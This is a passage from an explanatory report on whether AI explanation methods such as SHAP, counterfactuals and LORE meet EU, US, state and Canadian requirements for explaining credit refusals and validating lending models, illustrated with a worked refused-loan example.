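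Everyone saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual case. These were SHAP scores, counterfactuals generated with the method that Mothilal and colleagues developed, and a pair of rules from a method called LORE, one for the actual decision and one for the opposite decision. The experts judged whether each explanation would help a customer in three ways:

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Understand the reasons | Contest the decision | Check that it was lawful and fair |
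|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Insufficient | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| SHAP, this case | 8 | Insufficient, by a small majority | Evenly split | Inadequate |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | No agreement | Suitable, by a small majority | Inadequate |
| LORE rules | 4 | Insufficient | Inadequate or undecided | Divided |

Counterfactuals did best for contesting the decision, the purpose that the CJEU considers most important. One expert thought they would let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought they would please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but could not see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The experts reacted in much the same way whether or not the refusal was correct.

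The experts often struggled to understand the explanations, which suggests that ordinary customers would too. Several wanted plain text alongside the charts. In two of the interviews, the experts argued that the bank should also justify the decision. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complies with the GDPR.

With so few participants, a "small majority" could depend on one person. The experts were also guessing how customers would react, and the researchers designed the study before the 2025 judgment clarified the legal standard. The study is therefore better evidence of the objections lawyers might raise than of how a court would rule. One participant raised a more basic objection, that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". This is true of someone who can prove the file is wrong, but the CJEU was concerned with people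 who do not know what to argue.

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from the law. They derived requirements for explanations from data protection, company law, product safety and liability, and found that each area needs different properties. Existing methods did not fully meet the requirements of any area. The main weaknesses were poor faithfulness, which they call correctness, and the lack of any estimate of how likely an explanation is to be right. They suggest using several methods to spot errors, but note that there is no established way to resolve disagreements between them. The Court's later insistence on what a company "actually applied" makes poor faithfulness a more serious problem.

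The Dutch authority's draft guidance, as reported by PPC Land, accepts SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as useful techniques but finds that none of them explains a decision completely enough on its own. It finds no adequate technique for the most opaque models, and would require organisations to work out whether they can explain such a model before they deploy it. It also rejects a language model's explanation of itself, because the model cannot examine its own parameters. That objection does not apply to a language model that only puts separately calculated scores into words.

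The draft is less convincing about what to tell people. It says a personal explanation should include the weights of the factors and the intermediate steps. For a large model, this could produce the kind of detailed description that the CJEU considered insufficient. Its example of a good notice to an applicant names the requested loan amount as the factor with the most significant impact. This is clear, but the most significant factor can change with the comparison the lender uses, and the example does not state one. The authority planned to publish the final version later in 2026.

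### The refused loan under the Court's test

Suppose the lender in the loan example sends only the feature scores, −0.13 for the missed payment and −0.09 for debt. These show which data the model used, but not whether changing either fact would have led to approval. A court could reasonably find that the scores do not describe the principles the lender actually applied, and few applicants would find them intelligible.

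The CJEU's judgment requires the lender to tell the applicant which personal data it used, and a single counterfactual can leave some of it out. For example, "We would have approved your application if you spent 20% of your income on debt" is true, short and close to what the court suggested, but it omits the missed payment.

The lender could meet both requirements by combining the data with the effect of changing each item:

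> Our model estimated your chance of repaying at 66%, and we require at least 80%. It used two facts: you spend 45% of your income on debt, and your credit file shows one missed payment. We would have approved your application if you spent 20% of your income on debt, or if your file showed no missed payment.

This notice would probably satisfy the Court. It names the data, gives the threshold and shows how the result depends on each fact. The lender only needs to run the model three times to write it, without calculating feature scores.

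A model with thirty inputs would be harder to explain in this way. The lender could list all the data but would have to choose which variations to describe, and the Court has not said how to choose them. If no single change would have led to approval, describing changes to one input at a time would not show how the inputs worked together. The choice of variations can also determine whether the applicant discovers discrimination. In a Finnish case that the Dutch draft describes, a man learned that he would have received a loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. He would not have learned this from a notice that described only changes to his income.

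An explanation could also meet the Court's standard without serving its purpose. In the FCA's experiment, people who saw the algorithm's logic objected less often to flawed logic than people who saw a list of all the available data. A lender could send both, but the experiment did not test this.

The Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers some help in challenging whether a refusal was right, which the Court's test does not cover. Article 18(3) requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, and only on what is necessary and proportionate. An applicant who learns that the lender counted an old missed payment could therefore argue that it was no longer relevant. Górski would require the lender to give its reasons for counting the payment, but the directive is too new for courts to have settled whether it requires this.

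## Whether explanations satisfy US credit law and financial supervisors

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles a refused applicant to an adverse action notice. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Unlike the GDPR right, this duty applies even when a person has reviewed the decision.

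Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for denying credit. A lender may not write only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal policies. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the application. It can write just "length of residence", even if the problem was that the applicant had moved in too recently. A US notice must therefore accurately identify which factors mattered, but the applicant may have to guess how or why they did.

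### When a true reason is too vague

The regulation includes a sample form that lists 23 reasons and an open-ended option, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A typical reason is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." The form works for a lender that uses a few familiar inputs, but a lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs may refuse someone for a reason the form does not list.

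The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), requires a lender to give precise reasons even if its model is too opaque for the lender to identify them, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In practice, a lender that cannot identify the reasons should not use the model.

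The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the reasons listed on the sample form when these do not accurately or specifically identify the real ones. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "income insufficient" may be the closest reason on the form, but it is false. A reason can also be true but too vague. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too broad, and the lender would need to add details such as the type of business or goods. Without those details, the customer could not check the reason or act on it.

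This complicates Nair and colleagues' advice to group related inputs so that a notice does not repeat itself, because wider groups tend to have vaguer names.

### What remains of the circulars

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to a summary of the CFPB's withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, the agency now generally avoids issuing guidance and did not question the content of what it withdrew. The status of the 2023 circular is less clear. The CFPB's page marks it as archived, but the NCLC's library labels the 2022 circular as withdrawn and not the 2023 one.

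Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require it. Enforcement has changed more than the law. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. Applicants can sue lenders themselves, but those who receive a vague notice may not realise they have a claim.

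The CFPB also changed Regulation B in 2026, but not its rules on notices. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the new rule took effect on 21 July, after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In the rule, the agency takes the position that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) lists two further changes, which weaken the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over all three changes in October, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

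If the rule stands, an applicant who discovers that a model rejects applicants from one ethnic group far more often will have a weaker claim under ECOA unless the lender intended the disparity. An accurate notice would not help much, because a list of neutral inputs doesn't show whether the lender intended to discriminate.

### The refused loan in a US notice

Using entries from the sample form, the lender in the loan example could write:

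> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reasons are:
> delinquent past or present credit obligations with others;
> excessive obligations in relation to income.

Both reasons are true and probably specific enough. But the notice leaves out the 66% estimate and the 80% threshold, so the applicant cannot tell how close the decision was. It also does not mention that the two facts together caused the refusal, or that changing either one would have led to approval. It does not identify the missed payment or explain why the lender may count it.

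The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies when a refusal relies on a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. An applicant could then find and dispute a wrongly recorded missed payment. The bureau would have to investigate, but the lender would not have to reopen the application.

PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused credit over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record.

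The commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. The loan scorecard deducts 20 points for high debt and 30 for a missed payment. Suppose 20% of all applicants have high debt and 20% have a missed payment, so the average deductions are 4 and 6 points. Suppose also that everyone who only just passed scored 570 points, which means they have ordinary debt and one missed payment.

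| Comparison group | Shortfall on debt | Shortfall on missed payment | Reasons on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 − 4 = 16 | 30 − 6 = 24 | Missed payment, debt |
| Applicants who only just passed | 20 − 0 = 20 | 30 − 30 = 0 | Debt |

With the second method, the notice would not mention the missed payment, even though removing it would reverse the refusal. The commentary also forbids lenders from leaving out a principal reason, so the applicant could object, but only after learning that the missed payment was on record.

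### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from January 2027 to businesses that already use it for significant decisions, including those about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The state's privacy agency finalised the rules in September 2025. A business must notify people before it uses the technology on them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. On request, a business must explain the logic well enough for people to understand how the system processed their data to produce its output, but it does not have to disclose trade secrets.

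The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

These rules may add little for the refused loan, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that lenders handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. This information includes most of the data in a consumer loan application. The rules matter more to job applicants, whom ECOA does not protect.

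Colorado's amended AI law applies to banks more directly. From 1 January 2027, banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A refused applicant in Colorado should therefore see a missed payment in the data even if the notice mentions only debt. Seeing the data is more useful for finding false entries than a longer list of reasons would be.

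### What validators use explanations for

Bank supervisors are more interested in whether the bank understands and can control its model. Much of the evidence comes from model validation, where explanations have three main uses.

**Implausible relationships.** If a plot of feature scores showed the predicted chance of repayment rising with the number of missed payments, something would probably be wrong. Perhaps the few borrowers with many missed payments got loans only because they had a guarantor, which is not in the model's data. The validator should confirm the pattern by changing the input and rerunning the model, because feature scores alone can be misleading about whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

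A model's input can act as a proxy for a protected trait such as race or sex. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. Feature scores measure how heavily a model relies on rent records, but not how closely those records track race. To check that, a validator needs data on both race and rent records, but US lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending. They often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error.

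Borrowers and the economy change after a bank trains its model, which is known as drift. A shift in which inputs matter most can be an early warning, since it appears long before loans default. But SHAP scores can also shift just because the comparison group has changed, so a shift is a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault.

### The end of SR 11-7

From 2011, US model validators followed SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

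The new guidance keeps the main parts of validation: a bank should check that a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. The guidance mentions interpretability only once, listing "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as possible alternatives when evaluating a model's theoretical construction is impractical. Supervisors therefore accept explanation methods as one kind of evidence, but a bank could validate a model without them.

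The guidance is also weaker than a rule, because ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers boosted trees and ordinary neural networks but excludes generative AI and AI agents. In April the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including these excluded systems.

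The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term introduced by a recent executive order, and includes credit decisions among the uses that examiners may evaluate. Examiners can consider how serious a failure would be and how much authority the bank has handed over, rather than how sophisticated the technology is. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that explainability is one of many factors in rating a use's risk, and that the framework creates no enforceable standards. The framework also recognises that an opaque system can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law, but this does not change the bank's legal duties.

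*Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions about AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has given them a list of questions, documents and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A bank may therefore face detailed questions about explanations without any binding standard for a good answer.

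### Models that nobody can fully explain

Canada has moved in the other direction. Its financial supervisor, OSFI, published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models at all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. OSFI expects stricter controls for riskier models. In the 2023 draft, it already expected validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders could understand a model.

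Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed that draft alongside guidelines from Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Most of the guidelines did not mention explainability, but a bank could hardly meet their requirements for documentation and independent validation without it. Complexity also raises a model's risk rating, which triggers stricter checks, so explainability matters most for the models that are hardest to explain. Supervisors differed over models that banks buy from other companies. The Emirati standard treats a model that the bank does not fully understand as unfit for purpose, while the Japanese principles allow validation based on the best information available.

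Their paper proposes how supervisors could handle models that fall short. To justify using a complex model, a bank should first have to show how much better it performs than a simpler one in widely different scenarios. If the improvement is clear and significant and the gap in explainability is limited, the supervisor could grant a waiver. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen its data controls and human oversight, and install "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, it would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

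Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, because an error could leave the bank short of money in a crisis. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain risks, or limiting how far such models can reduce the requirement. Such a limit reduces the damage from a bad model without requiring anyone to understand it. The international Basel III rules already set one, an output floor of 72.5%. If the standard method gives risk-weighted assets of $10 billion and the bank's own models give $6 billion, the bank must use $7.25 billion. A stricter floor of, say, 85% would raise that to $8.5 billion.

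Nothing comparable exists for a loan applicant. A lender with a waiver would still have to give each refused applicant specific reasons under ECOA. A circuit breaker that reacts to extreme conditions would not detect one false entry in a credit file. Human oversight is also a doubtful substitute for explainability, because reviewers often follow wrong advice. The proposal makes most sense for risks that a bank can measure across a portfolio.

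Banks and supervisors may mean different things by an explainable system. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities about consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering. The banks and supervisors disagreed about how much an explanation should cover, though a study of five organisations cannot show how common this disagreement is. Kuiper and colleagues recommend separating requirements to explain the model from requirements to explain the wider system, which includes the data, the people and the decisions around it. This distinction is useful because a supervisor could not learn from even a perfect set of feature scores who chose the model's decision threshold or what happens when a loan officer overrides the model.

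### Testing the tools on lending models

Testing can partly answer whether explanation tools are good enough for these purposes. FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford on *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They trained credit models of varying complexity on US credit bureau data, then tested open-source tools and tools from seven technology companies on finding reasons for adverse action notices, managing model risk, and detecting and reducing disparities between groups.

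For the notices, the researchers checked whether changing the inputs a tool had named moved the model's prediction. Some tools reliably found inputs that mattered, for complex models as well as simple ones. Others did much worse, and no tool was best at everything. A lender therefore has to test a tool on its own model and cannot assume the tool works because it uses a well-known method.

The fairness results were less favourable to explanations. A traditional remedy is to find the inputs that contribute most to a disparity and drop them. This worked less well than automatically searching many alternative models for one that was accurate and had a smaller disparity. A model can often reconstruct the information in a dropped input from the remaining inputs, so knowing the source of a disparity does not necessarily show how to remove it.

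The 2022 results are several years old, and the tools and models have since changed. In a later FinRegLab study, Zhao and Cochran measured how complex models affect approvals and defaults, so their study does not update the comparison of explanation tools. The 2022 tests also judged explanations against the model itself. They did not measure whether applicants understood the reasons or could use them to find a mistake.

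### Testing results instead of explaining them

If explanations are this unreliable, a supervisor could rely on results instead. Suppose the loan model predicts an 80% chance of repayment for each of 1,000 borrowers, and only 740 repay. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a shortfall that large, so the bank should investigate regardless of the feature scores. The supervisor can also compare approval rates across groups to find disparities. These tests measure outcomes that matter directly to the bank or its customers, and they don't require access to the model's inner workings.

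Outcome tests are slow, though, because a bank may wait a year or more to learn who defaults. By then it may have made thousands of bad loans. Limits on a model's use reduce these losses, and SR 26-2 suggests them when a bank has to use a model before validation is complete. For example, a lender could restrict a new model to small loans and raise the limit as repayments come in.

A harder problem is that the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In the loan example, it refuses everyone with high debt and a missed payment, so it cannot use new repayment data to check the model's extra drop of 0.10 that leads to those refusals. An explanation can at least show a validator this drop, and the validator can then ask whether the original data support it.

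To test this properly, the lender would have to approve some of these applicants anyway. If it lent to 100 of them and 66 repaid, the true repayment rate would probably lie between about 56% and 75%, below the lender's threshold of 80%. That result would support the refusals, but 34 borrowers would have defaulted.
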